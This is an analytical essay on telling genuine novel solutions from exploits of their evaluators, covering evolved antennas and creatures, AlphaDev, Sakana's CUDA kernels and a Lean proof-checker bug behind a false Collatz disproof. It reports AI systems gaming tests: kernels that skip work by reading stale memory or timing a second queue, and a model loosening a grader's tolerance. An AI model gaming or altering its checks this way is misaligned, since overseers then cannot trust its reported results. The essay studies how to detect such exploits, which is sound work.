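In March 2006 NASA launched Space Technology 5 (ST5), a mission of three satellites about half a metre across. Each carried an antenna that SpaceRef's *'Borg' Computer Collective Designs NASA Space Antenna* compares to a bent paper clip. NASA's *Evolved Antenna* says the unusual shape was to be expected because most human designers would never think of it.

The antenna that Linden, Hornby and colleagues designed had to meet a precise specification. Its signal in every direction between 40° and 80° from the vertical had to be at least as strong as that of an ideal antenna radiating equally in all directions. It also had to reflect little power at its transmitting and receiving frequencies, and fit into a cylinder 15 cm high and 15 cm wide. An evolutionary algorithm assembled candidates from short pieces of wire, and a simulator calculated how each would radiate.

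While the first evolved antenna was undergoing flight tests, NASA moved the mission to a lower orbit, so the antenna also had to cover directions nearer the vertical. The first design had four identical arms, and this symmetry kept it from sending any signal straight up. The team switched to a single bent wire and changed the fitness function to multiply penalties for reflected power, weak signals and unevenness around the antenna. They had a new antenna in less than a month. Engineers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center tested it in an anechoic chamber, a room whose walls absorb radio waves, and confirmed that it met the specification.

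The team also compared the evolved antenna with a conventional one that a contractor had designed for the mission. Each satellite carries two antennas. On a mock-up, two conventional antennas achieved an efficiency of 38%, one of each kind achieved 80%, and two evolved antennas achieved 93%. These figures come from the evolved antenna's designers, but the customer seems to have favored it too. Microwave Journal quotes Victor Sank, who led communications for ST5, as saying that he would have specified evolved antennas in all six positions if he had known about them in time. Each satellite flew with one evolved antenna.

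This antenna is a genuine solution, and its designers had guarded against the weakness of Thompson's circuit. According to a bibliographer's note on Hornby, Lohn and Linden (2011), *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, they scored designs with random errors added, like those in manufacturing, and kept the worse score. A shape that worked only when bent precisely would therefore have scored lower than one that tolerated small errors.

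Thompson's circuit, the radios and the antenna all looked wrong to people who knew the subject, but tests under conditions that the evaluator had not covered told them apart. Thompson heated his circuit with a light bulb and tried it in another corner of the chip, researchers watched the radios' output for longer, and engineers measured the antenna's real radio waves in a chamber instead of simulating them. Such a test is easy for an antenna because its specification sets numerical requirements. It is harder for some designs in current science, where the only quick evaluator is a simulator or a learned model and a physical test is slow or expensive.

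### Falling, somersaulting and walking on elbows

Inside a simulator, even the laws of physics are part of the evaluator and can have faults. In 1994 Karl Sims bred simulated creatures made of blocks, with simple neural networks to control their joints. He wanted them to walk, and scored them by their average speed during ten simulated seconds. The creatures evolved to be tall and rigid and to fall over, which moved them quite fast. Some added a somersault to get further. Sims solved the problem by letting each creature settle before the scoring began.

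Peter Krcah bred creatures to jump and first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into towers that scored well without moving. He then scored how far the block that had started lowest rose above the ground, but fixing the first fault led the search to another, much as with KataGo. Some very tall creatures now appeared to jump almost ten times as high as before. When he watched them, he saw that they were long poles with heavy heads, which toppled over and swung their feet into the air.

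The elbow-walking robot looked just as suspicious at first, but it was a genuine solution to the task. Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to be able to keep walking after an injury, so they used a simulator to build a large collection of gaits in advance. Their algorithm searched for the fastest gait for every combination of how much of the time each foot touched the ground. The team assumed that no gait could keep all six feet off the ground all the time, but the algorithm found one in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. Lehman and colleagues note that the scoring excluded the first few tenths of a second, when the robot was still on its feet. The team did this on purpose, to judge the steady gait and not the starting position, so the robot was not exploiting a scoring error.

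Two more cases in the collection show that a suspiciously good score is not enough to tell whether a solution is an exploit. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved controllers for the brakes that stop an aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected the search to take many generations, but near-perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They applied a force too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero and the simulator treated the landing as perfectly gentle. Babak Hodjat's system produced a program for routing signals that seemed to have too few rules to do the job. His team suspected an exploit, but the program was correct on every possible input. It needed fewer rules because it relied on the fixed order in which the software evaluated them. Both teams were right to be suspicious, and both had to examine the solution or the simulator to find out what had happened.

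Experts who judged a solution by its form were sometimes right as well. Marc Schoenauer's team used echoes from controlled explosions to map underground rock layers, and got excellent scores on a standard geological measure. An expert said nobody with the slightest experience of seismic data could accept the results, because they showed chaotic piles of polyhedral rocks.

Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved controllers for real two-wheeled robots that had to drive towards a light, and many of the robots reached it by spinning in loops. Spinning worked at higher speeds than the textbook method of steering gently from side to side, even though it looks wasteful by comparison. It also coped better with differences between robots and was less likely to leave a robot stuck in a corner.

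According to Watson and Ficici, a very large share of the possible settings produce spinning, while few provide the delicate balance that the textbook method needs, so a random search is much more likely to find spinning. Lehman and colleagues explain many of the exploits in a similar way, since using a loophole in the score is often simpler than doing the task. Falling over, for example, takes less coordination than walking. In both cases the algorithm found something strange because the solutions that are easiest to reach by random variation are not the ones engineers think of first. This can make good solutions strange as well as bad ones, so strangeness is weaker evidence of an exploit.

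Some strangeness has nothing to do with the score. One of Krcah's swimming creatures had a small fin on its back that did nothing, left over from a large block early in its ancestry that mutations could shrink but not delete. Evolved computer programs similarly tend to fill up with junk code, because random changes to junk do no harm, so the program's offspring keep working. Such a program may be almost unreadable whether it does its job or exploits its evaluator.

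### Counting the anecdotes

Lehman and colleagues sort their stories by what surprised the researchers: a badly chosen fitness function, a bug, a solution better than anyone expected, or a resemblance to living things. Counting the exploits requires a different sorting. They report 32 anecdotes but do not number them. One also gets 32 by splitting each titled story that covers more than one team's work into a case per team, counting the stories about the program-repair system GenProg as a single case, and leaving out Thompson's circuit, which the paper retells as a comparison.

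| Class | Sorting rule | Number | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | The score came from a fault in the fitness function, test or simulator, and the solution did not do what the researchers wanted | 14 | Falling walkers; somersaulting jumpers; GenProg's false repairs; networks that ignored the food and ate every second item; organisms that played dead during a test; a lens 20 metres thick; carbon atoms all at one point; impossible rock layers; twitching swimmers; vibrating soft robots; a board-game player that crashed its opponents; the aircraft brake; game characters that walked up walls; endless points in the video game Q*bert |
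| Genuine | The solution did what the researchers wanted, without help from a fault | 8 | The elbow walker; spinning light-seekers; the compact routing program; a robot arm that swung itself round with its main motor disabled; robots that misled rivals about food; tables and dance music; prize-winning art; galloping soft robots |
| In between | The solution did the scored task, but probably only under the conditions of the scoring, or in a way that defeated the purpose of the experiment | 2 | An organism that followed a trail and stopped by counting steps; a robot hand, disabled on purpose, that forced itself open against a box |
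| Not sorted | The surprise was not about how a solution earned its score | 8 | The useless fin; junk code; a picture of a car bred from an alien face; five findings about how populations evolve, and parasites that appeared where there was no fitness function |

The parasites are one of the five findings in the last row. The other four concern organisms that doubled their genomes, harmful mutations that occurred as a complex function evolved, a link between genome size and mutation rate, and genes that reduced fitness but survived because they overlapped with essential ones.

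GenProg, a system that rewrites faulty programs until they pass a set of tests, has produced false repairs that clearly exploited those tests. When the tests for a sorting program checked whether its output was in order, GenProg made the program return an empty list, which is never out of order. In another experiment, one candidate deleted the files containing the correct answers, after which the test gave every candidate a perfect score.

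Other cases are arguable. The board-game player requested a move so far away that its opponents ran out of memory trying to represent the board. It won those matches under the contest's rules, so the move was an exploit only if the goal was to play well. Thompson's circuit, if included, would be a third case in between.

Of the 24 sorted cases, 14 (58%) are exploits. This percentage is not a good estimate of the chance that a strange solution is an exploit, or of the base rate of exploits among evolved solutions, because the cases are not a random sample. Lehman and colleagues asked for surprising stories on the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and selected what they call a "greatest hits" collection. People had no reason to submit runs that produced ordinary, working designs. The 14 exploits could have come from 100 high-scoring solutions or from 100,000, and the base rate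 would be a thousand times lower in the second case.

The collection cannot be used to estimate the likelihood ratio either. It includes only cases that surprised somebody, so nearly all of its exploits and nearly all of its genuine solutions look strange.

Even among strange solutions, 58% may be far too high or too low. Lehman and colleagues say that most unexpected results went unpublished because they had thwarted the researchers' plans, so a call for untold stories may have attracted a disproportionate number of exploits. But the organisers wanted to show that evolution is creative, which may have favoured genuine solutions, and nobody could submit an exploit that had gone unnoticed. Lehman and colleagues suggest that the most common surprise in their field is probably a mismatch between what researchers meant to select and what they selected. This is an informed opinion, and they propose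 a survey to measure how often surprises occur.

Calculating a base rate requires counting all the high-scoring solutions from some set of runs, including the ordinary ones. Bird and Layzell come closer to providing this count than the collection does, because they give the total number of runs. Ten of their 20 runs produced real oscillators, but they do not say how many of the other ten produced radios.

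## Fast code: a genuine sorting routine and GPU programs that cheated their tests

Engineers trying to speed up software can score programs automatically. Tests compare a program's output with the correct output, and a timer measures how long the program takes. But the tests may cover only some of the inputs users will supply, and the timer doesn't count work done before it starts or after it stops.

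In 2023 an AI system at Google DeepMind wrote a sorting routine with a strange step in its code, which looked wrong but was correct. In 2025 the company Sakana AI announced GPU programs that were strange because of their reported speeds, which were too high to be real.

### A sorting step that looked like a mistake

Programs that sort long lists usually break them into short pieces, so they run the routines for sorting three, four or five items many times. Engineers had refined these routines for decades before *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) reported better ones. The system it describes, AlphaDev, learned to write them as a one-player game, adding one machine instruction per turn, such as copying a number or comparing two numbers. Its reward depended on how well the program sorted test lists and on how short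 or fast the program was.

AlphaDev found a routine that sorts three items in 17 instructions, one fewer than the best human version. For four items it matched the human version's 28 instructions, and for five it needed 42 instead of 46.

The standard routine for sorting three numbers first compares the second and third and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. After this step, the numbers are A, B and C, with B no larger than C. The human version then calculates the smallest number as min(A, B, C). AlphaDev's version leaves out C and calculates min(A, B), which saves an instruction.

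On its own, the shortened part would be a bug. Given 2, 3, 1, it would return 2, 3, 2. But it never receives 2, 3, 1, because the first comparison has already changed that list to 2, 1, 3, which it sorts correctly. After that comparison, C cannot be smaller than B, so the shortened part doesn't need to check for that.

Mankowitz and Michi (2023), in *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms*, write that the step "looks like a mistake but is actually a shortcut", and compare it to Move 37. But the step is much easier to verify than Move 37. Three different numbers can come in only six orders, equal numbers add a few more cases, and a program that only compares and moves numbers handles all lists with the same ordering in the same way. The tests for three items could therefore cover every possibility, and if a routine passes them all, its odd appearance is no reason to doubt it. The team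 also proved by brute force that no routine for three items can have fewer than 17 instructions, which took more than three days of computing.

The team translated the routines into C++ and submitted them to LLVM's standard C++ library, whose maintainers accepted them after a review. They were the first change to that part of the library in over a decade. Mankowitz and colleagues measured improvements of up to 70% for lists of five items and about 1.7% for lists of more than 250,000.

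It is fair to call this a modest advance. The new step saves a single instruction, and long lists sort less than 2% faster. The 70% also overstates the new idea's contribution, because part of the gain came from "branchless" code, which runs the same instructions whatever the input. The best human routines for these short lists were already branchless. An older search method also found routines as short as AlphaDev's, with less computation, when the team gave it a good human routine to start from. However, it failed when it had to start from nothing, and AlphaDev beat it on routines that accept lists of varying length.

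AlphaDev's most impressive score came with a weaker evaluator. AlphaDev wrote a routine for decoding numbers in one of Google's data formats, and it decoded single values about three times as fast as the human version. The team tested the routine on 80 inputs chosen to cover common uses, not on every possible input. There is no sign of a fault, but one would have been easier to miss than in the sorting routines.

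### Sakana's hundredfold speed-ups

Most large AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many calculations at once. A program that runs on a GPU is called a kernel, and it typically does one job, such as multiplying two matrices. PyTorch, a widely used software library, includes ready-made kernels, but specialists can often use CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its GPUs, to write faster ones for a particular job.

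*KernelBench*, by Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, uses 250 tasks to test whether language models can do this specialist work. In each task, the model is given PyTorch code and must write a faster kernel with the same output. The best models initially matched PyTorch's speed in fewer than 20% of cases.

On 20 February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI reported far better results. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which several language models propose kernels, an evaluator tests and times them, and the models receive the fastest correct ones before trying again. According to the report, the system matched or beat PyTorch on 186 of the 250 tasks, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times on those tasks and more than 50 times on a few. The announcement emphasised the largest gains, claiming "speedups as high as 10—100x" (quoted in the newsletter Import AI,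 2025).

Sakana already knew that its system could cheat. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025) mentions that the company had thrown out some early results because the system reused answers from an earlier PyTorch run.

Other people then tried the published kernels. Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*, a repost of a TechCrunch story, reports that one user measured a threefold slowdown instead of a speed-up, and that Lucas Beyer of OpenAI found a subtle error in Sakana's code. Sakana credits another user, main_horse, with helping to discover that the system had cheated. The system had found a fault in how the evaluation code handled memory, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

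The research organisation METR had already met a fault of this kind. METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), published six days before Sakana's report, describes removing one result that was "way too fast". An evaluator of this type runs the PyTorch code to get the correct answer, which stays in the GPU's memory after the evaluator frees that space. When the new kernel requests space for its output, it may receive the same space, with the correct answer still in it. A kernel that does nothing then passes, because the evaluator finds the correct answer where the output should be.

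A kernel can benefit from this by accident. If a bug makes it write nothing, it will pass the test, and it will run extremely fast because it does no work. A system that keeps the fastest "correct" kernels will then select it and show it to the models as an example to build on.

Sakana apologised, tightened its evaluator and promised to revise its results. Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"* relays a Nikkei Asia report in which Ha expected the real gain to be "closer to the 10% to 100% level", or 1.1 to 2 times as fast. In the replacement paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, published that September, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a revised system on 200 of the tasks and got an average speed-up of 3.13 times. When they excluded the tasks they considered flawed, 88 by their own list, the average fell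 to 1.49.

The original report's median, 1.52, was close to this corrected average. The two figures cover different tasks and measure different things, so the agreement may be partly luck. But a few absurd scores barely affect a median, while a headline about the largest speed-ups is based almost entirely on such scores. This is because kernels that skip the work tend to be at the top when thousands are ranked by speed.

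### What the chip can do

A hundredfold speed-up can be real, because a badly written program can easily be a hundred times slower than a good one. Whether it is possible for a particular task depends on how much work the task requires and how fast the chip can do it. Engineers call the limit these set on speed the "speed of light" for that task.

Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update by the benchmark's makers, calculates the minimum time an Nvidia H100, the GPU model Sakana used, needs to multiply two 4096 × 4096 matrices of 16-bit numbers. The standard method takes 2 × 4096³ operations, or about 137 billion. The chip can perform at most about 990 trillion a second, so the arithmetic takes at least 0.138 milliseconds. The chip also has to read both matrices from memory and write the result, and moving those 96 or so megabytes at 3.35 terabytes a second takes at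 least 0.029 milliseconds. Because the chip can calculate and move data at the same time, the minimum is the larger figure, 0.138 milliseconds.

Suppose that PyTorch does this multiplication in 0.2 milliseconds. A new kernel can then be at most about 1.4 times as fast. A reported speed-up of 100 would mean a time of 0.002 milliseconds, roughly a seventieth of the minimum. Some methods of multiplying matrices need fewer operations than the standard one, so a kernel that took slightly less than the minimum time might be genuine. But no method could even move the data in 0.002 milliseconds.

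A single percentage is sometimes enough to limit how large a speedup is possible. Lange and colleagues mention in their February report that FlashAttention 2, a well-known kernel used in language models, reaches 35% of the H100's theoretical peak. The same arithmetic can therefore run at most 1/0.35, or about 2.9, times as fast on that chip. The kernel's successor, which human engineers designed for this generation of chips, reaches 75% and is 1.5 to 2 times as fast as FlashAttention 2.

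A score above a correctly calculated limit is about the strongest evidence of a fault that a score can provide, because genuine solutions never exceed the limit. A score below the limit is much weaker evidence, but the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab still recommends a closer look at any kernel that comes very near it, because most well-optimised kernels are noticeably slower.

An evaluator makes this comparison only if somebody builds it in. Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues report in *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat* that entries with physically impossible scores got past the verifier in open kernel-writing competitions. Wafer, a company that uses AI agents to write kernels, describes in its *Case Study* (2026) a kernel that appeared to be 104 times as fast as PyTorch but was reading garbage from memory. It passed the company's checks until the team added a determinism check,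 which requires the same input to always give the same output.

The limit is also easy to get wrong, because it depends on the work the task requires, which may be far less than the PyTorch code does. One of Sakana's kernels ran 51 times as fast as PyTorch on a task that involved a diagonal matrix, in which every entry off the diagonal is zero. The PyTorch code did a full matrix multiplication anyway, while the kernel multiplied each row of the other matrix by one number. For matrices of the size in the Stanford example, this takes 17 million multiplications instead of 137 billion operations. An engineer who calculated the limit from the full multiplication could have rejected a correct kernel.

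In their September paper, Lange and colleagues still give this kernel as an example of cheating, because it was scored against a wasteful program. That label seems too harsh, since the kernel is a genuine solution if the goal is to get the right product quickly. The score is misleading as a measure of skill at writing kernels, but that is a fault in the task.

### Exploits in ordinary-looking code

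The same paper includes a kernel with a 123-fold speed-up whose source code looks carefully written. The task was to apply a convolution, a common operation in image processing, followed by several other steps. The kernel has nested loops for the convolution and comments about efficient memory use, but it ignores the result and outputs a constant.

This constant is the correct answer. One of the later steps was a softmax, which rescales a set of numbers so that they add up to 1. The task applied it to one number at a time, so the result was always 1 and the input could not affect the output. A comment in the kernel says so. Compilers, which turn source code into machine instructions, often delete calculations whose results are never used, and this probably explains the speed. Comparing outputs could not have exposed the kernel, because its output was correct. Someone skimming the code for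 anything strange could easily have missed it too, although the score was a clear warning.

Other exploits don't produce suspicious scores either. In KernelBench-Hard, a 2026 benchmark, one model submitted a call to an existing library instead of writing a kernel. Another loosened the grader's tolerance, the margin of error it allows in an answer. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 failed without cheating or altering the grader.

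The library call is the most ordinary of these. Programmers write such calls every day, and this one gives correct output at the library's normal speed. For a company that only wanted faster software, it might be the best solution. It is an exploit here because the benchmark is meant to measure whether a model can write the kernel itself. GLM-5.2 failed the task and received a lower score, but that score was accurate.

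Tests also miss many exploits in larger programs. GSO, a benchmark in which models try to speed up real software, now has a separate detector for exploits. *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* reports that up to 30% of a model's attempts were exploits that the correctness tests missed.

A familiar appearance is therefore weak evidence that a solution is genuine. Suppose that 10% of high-scoring programs are exploits, and that half of the exploits and 90% of the genuine programs look ordinary. Of 1,000 programs, 50 exploits and 810 genuine solutions would look ordinary, so an ordinary-looking program would have about a 6% chance of being an exploit, down from 10%. If 30% of the programs were exploits, the chance would still be about 19%. In either case, a reviewer who examined only the strange programs would miss half of the exploits.

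### What the program touches

A better sign of cheating than strangeness is which parts of the system a program reads, changes or calls. A GPU kernel should read its inputs, do the calculation and write its output. It has no legitimate reason to access the grader's tolerance, the clock or an answer left behind by another program. AlphaDev's shortcut looked like a mistake, but it only compared and moved the numbers it was supposed to sort.

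Such a check reveals most of the common exploits that the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab lists. Some programs call a library they were supposed to replace, and others include a new kernel but never run it. Some leave their output memory untouched, so the evaluator reads the old answer. Others work in a second GPU queue while the clock times the first. A reviewer can look for each of these without deciding whether the code is strange.

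The check can also flag legitimate solutions. METR removed 17 solutions that used additional queues because it could not time them reliably. Some of these may have been valid, since using several queues is a normal way to speed up a GPU program.

Engineers can prevent an agent from changing some parts of the system. In AMD's *AgentKernelArena*, a benchmark for AI agents that write kernels, the agent may change only the kernel, and separate software compiles, tests and times it. This separation should stop the agent from loosening the tolerance, provided the agent can't bypass it, but it does not by itself prevent the kernel from calling a library.

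It also wouldn't stop the kernel with the constant output, which didn't access anything it shouldn't have. The fault was in the task, and it can be found by changing the inputs and checking whether the correct output changes. Lange and colleagues now exclude tasks whose output varies by less than 0.01 across different random inputs. KernelBench has repaired tasks with the same softmax problem.

Reviewers can use the score to decide which programs to examine first. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) describes a review of Sakana's public archive of about 30,000 kernels, for a comparison on 59 tasks. For each task, the researchers started with the fastest kernel that the archive listed as correct. If it gamed the task or merely called PyTorch, they rejected it and tried the next fastest, until they found an acceptable one or ran out.

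## AI mathematics: a false disproof of Collatz and a true proof of the Riemann hypothesis

A program's speed can be timed, but experts have traditionally had to read a proof to decide whether it is valid, which can take years. AI systems that do mathematics usually get a quicker evaluation from software that either scores a mathematical object, such as an arrangement of points, or checks an argument step by step.

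### Corners in almost the same place

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, uses an evolutionary algorithm to search for mathematical objects. A language model modifies short programs, and a verifier scores the object each program produces. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, published in November 2025, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner ran AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It matched the best known answer for most of them and found a better one for several.

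One improvement concerned Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. Mathematicians want to know how small such a set can be in a space with finitely many points. AlphaEvolve found three-dimensional sets slightly smaller than any known before. A second AI system then proved that the construction works, so the solution was genuine.

On another problem, the team wanted a polygon in which every corner has four other corners equally far from it. Their verifier counted distances as equal if they differed by no more than a tiny rounding error. AlphaEvolve put many of the corners in almost the same place, so the differences fell within that error and the polygon scored highly without solving the problem. Anyone who plotted it would have noticed, just as anyone could see that the robot arm had flipped its brick instead of stacking it. Exact calculation prevents this, as does tracking the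 largest possible rounding error and scoring the worst case. The team found that writing a verifier with no such loophole takes considerable human effort.

### A disproof that two checkers accepted

Lean is a proof assistant, a system in which people or AI models write theorems and proofs as computer code. Tools help them write the code and turn each proof into a fully detailed version. A small program called the *kernel* then checks every step of that version against a fixed set of logical rules, so Lean does not rely on the tools being correct. If the kernel has no bugs and accepts a proof, the theorem follows from Lean's axioms, no matter who wrote the proof or how ugly it is. Any program can have bugs, so Lean's developers advise people to run important proofs through other checkers as well, in the hope that a bug in one will not be in the next (Breitner, *Riemann con leche*, 2026).

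This precaution failed in July 2026 on the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. Every number anyone has tried does reach 1, and most mathematicians believe the conjecture, but nobody has proved it. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" in Lean that he had produced with AI assistance. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, the main outside checker.

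*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes two unrelated bugs, one in the kernel and one in nanoda. When someone defines a certain kind of mathematical object in terms of itself, the kernel builds an auxiliary definition and checks that instead. The auxiliary definition omitted unused parts of the original, so the kernel never checked them. An invalid expression in one of those parts could make the kernel accept a contradiction, from which any statement follows, including the Collatz conjecture itself. Nanoda did check those parts, but it failed to verify a name in another type of expression. Kumar's proof used an expression that the old version of nanoda wrongly accepted and placed it where the kernel did not check.

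On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short derivation of a contradiction that didn't mention Collatz, and reported the bug. De Moura's team pushed a fix an hour later. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug the week before. De Moura stresses that the fault was in the kernel's code, not in Lean's underlying logic. A researcher at OpenAI then used an AI model specialised in cybersecurity to find more mistakes in the kernel. Nanoda caught all of these, and Lean's developers have fixed them.

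Two independent checkers protect well against honest mistakes, because a mistake that one checker misses is unlikely to hit an unrelated bug in the other. They protect less well against a search for proofs that pass both, which will find the rare invalid proofs that exploit a bug in each.

It matters, then, whether somebody told Kumar's model to look for bugs. De Moura does not say what Kumar asked for, only that Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner wrote in December that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless somebody explicitly asked it to. He had seen only "publicity stunts" in which a person made an agent look sneaky. He does not name the Collatz case, but he knew about it because he had reviewed the fix. So somebody had probably asked the model to look for bugs, though neither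 man says so directly. The disproof is good evidence that AI can help find faults in a proof checker, but we can infer little from it about how often a model would cheat when asked for an honest proof.

An informed reader had good reason to distrust the disproof without reading it. Serious kernel bugs had been rare, but a counterexample to Collatz would have been more surprising than another bug. The proof could reach the bug only by sending a definition directly to the kernel, bypassing the tools that would normally have caught the error. This was weaker evidence against it, because legitimate proofs sometimes bypass those tools too, and one such proof appeared four months later.

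### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis is the 1859 conjecture that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. The zeta function encodes the prime numbers, and if the hypothesis is true, the number of primes up to any given size stays about as close as possible to its expected value.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis and a generalised version for a family of related functions. He released a four-page note and 175,187 files of Lean code, which total about 17 million lines and contain around 819,000 theorems and lemmas (Maier 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*). He published no paper, and he decided not to release a prose version he had drafted with Claude, which ran to more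 than 250,000 pages. Reading it at a page a minute, eight hours a day, would take about 520 days.

Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. Three days after the announcement, Maier wrote that nobody could explain the proof from beginning to end.

There were other reasons for suspicion. People claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis every year, and almost all are wrong. Anthropic's shares had started trading the day before. Some of the code used methods that skip Lean's usual checks and leave the kernel as the only safeguard.

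### How volunteers certified the proof in a day

In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), published eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London listed four questions to ask about AI-written Lean code. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered them for the Riemann proof. Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics, which human experts check carefully.

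Buzzard first asks whether the Lean code states the right theorem. He gives a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct but is false. The real theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Mistakes like this can make the formal statement of a famous theorem false or trivially true. Mathlib already had a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.

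Next, the code has to compile, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's files and got the same exported proof. This took 21 hours on a powerful rented machine, according to Jay (2026) in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*.

The third check is whether the code proves that exact statement. AI-written code might redefine a term so that the last line still reads "Riemann hypothesis" but means something easy to prove. Volunteers therefore wrote a separate file that contained only the official statement and relied only on Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was identical to the official statement.

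This check also deals with a complaint about the proof's intermediate definitions. Number 10's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a sceptical blog post, mentions critics who found some of them "vacuous", meaning that they had no real content. Such a definition may be useless, but it cannot make a false conclusion provable, because the kernel still requires every step from the axioms to the official statement to be valid. The proof's oddest passages were therefore the wrong basis for judging it.

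Finally, to check whether the proof exploits a bug in the kernel, as the Collatz disproof did, the volunteers gave the exported proof to Lean's kernel and to several other checkers, written by different people in different programming languages. Two of these, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that they can never accept a false theorem, provided standard set theory is sound. Breitner had only just finished con-leche. The work that led to it began on 30 July, five days after Kumar published his disproof. The exported proof was inert, so any malicious code in Alpöge's files could not have interfered with the checkers.

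The two communities declared "full confidence" in the proof. Some of the longest runs were still going, including one Buzzard was waiting for, but nothing had rejected it. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports Rubinstein's own checks at the University of Waterloo, which also finished on 21 November. Lean's kernel accepted all 175,187 files, and nanoda found no errors in the 1,484,729 declarations on which the main theorems depend.

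By then the proof's appearance mattered little, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a sceptic started at odds of 1,000 to 1 against the proof and thought an invalid proof had a one in a million chance of passing all these checks. After the proof passed, the sceptic should have put the odds at 1,000 to 1 in its favour. If its unreadability had made the starting odds 10,000 to 1 against, the final odds would still have been 100 to 1 in favour. The one in a million is invented, and before July many people would have underestimated the chance that an invalid proof could pass two checkers with undiscovered bugs. But that chance depends on the quality of the checks, which people can improve without reading the proof.

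### What people had expected

Few people thought that AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that forecasters on the website Metaculus expected a proof in the 2040s as recently as July, and around 2035 just before the announcement. He adds that many of them do not update their forecasts often, so they probably expected a proof somewhat earlier than 2035, but still well after 2026. Claude, when asked, estimated a 0.05% chance of a proof within a particular 40-day period.

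A strong hint had come in October, when an OpenAI model proved that the zeta function has no zeros in the outer parts of the region where they might have been. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) quotes the number theorist Frank Calegari, who called this a result that "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH".

Once the Lean code was out, experts judged the proof much more accurately than forecasters had predicted the date. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected the proof to stand because a Lean certificate is the strongest check available. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who compiled the code himself, put the chance that anything was "fishy" at about zero. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester was more surprised by the 250,000 pages than by the claim.

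The forecasters had been wrong about what AI could do, and anyone who dismissed the Riemann proof as too good to be true would have made the same mistake. The theorem surprised nobody, since mathematicians had long believed it and had built whole fields on it. The Collatz disproof, however, contradicted what mathematicians believed about numbers, which was a much better reason for suspicion than a belief about what a new AI system could do.

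### The 722 manuscripts

Two famous cases are a small sample. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, most of them written by an unreleased model. The company claimed to have completely solved 63% of these problems and special cases of another 27%. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems.

By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three of the papers, and 14 others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level. Buzzard notes that the withdrawn papers shared a sign error and that none came with Lean code. At least 17 of the 722 papers (2.4%) therefore had faults, and mathematicians had had only four days to look for more. A wrong sign is an ordinary mistake, but it fits the definition of an exploit if the paper passed because its evaluator missed the error.

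Reactions to individual papers varied widely. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that one of the proofs would have earned a human "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked", according to The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026). The Fields Medal is among the highest honours in mathematics. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper solving one of his favourite problems. He told her that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin".

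Lee does not say whether that paper was correct. Her colleague's reaction is sensible for an editor, because human authors who cannot explain their proof often do not have one, and nobody has months to spare for every unreadable submission. But editors learned from human authors to distrust unreadable proofs. If a model can prove a hard theorem and then write it up terribly, editors who follow the same rule may reject many correct papers.

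The 2.4% rate of known faults puts a rough limit on how informative bad writing could have been so far. If half of the 722 papers were very hard to read, and that half included all 17 papers with known faults, fewer than 5% of the hard-to-read papers would have had a known fault. To measure the likelihood ratio properly, people would have to grade the papers for readability before learning which ones were wrong.

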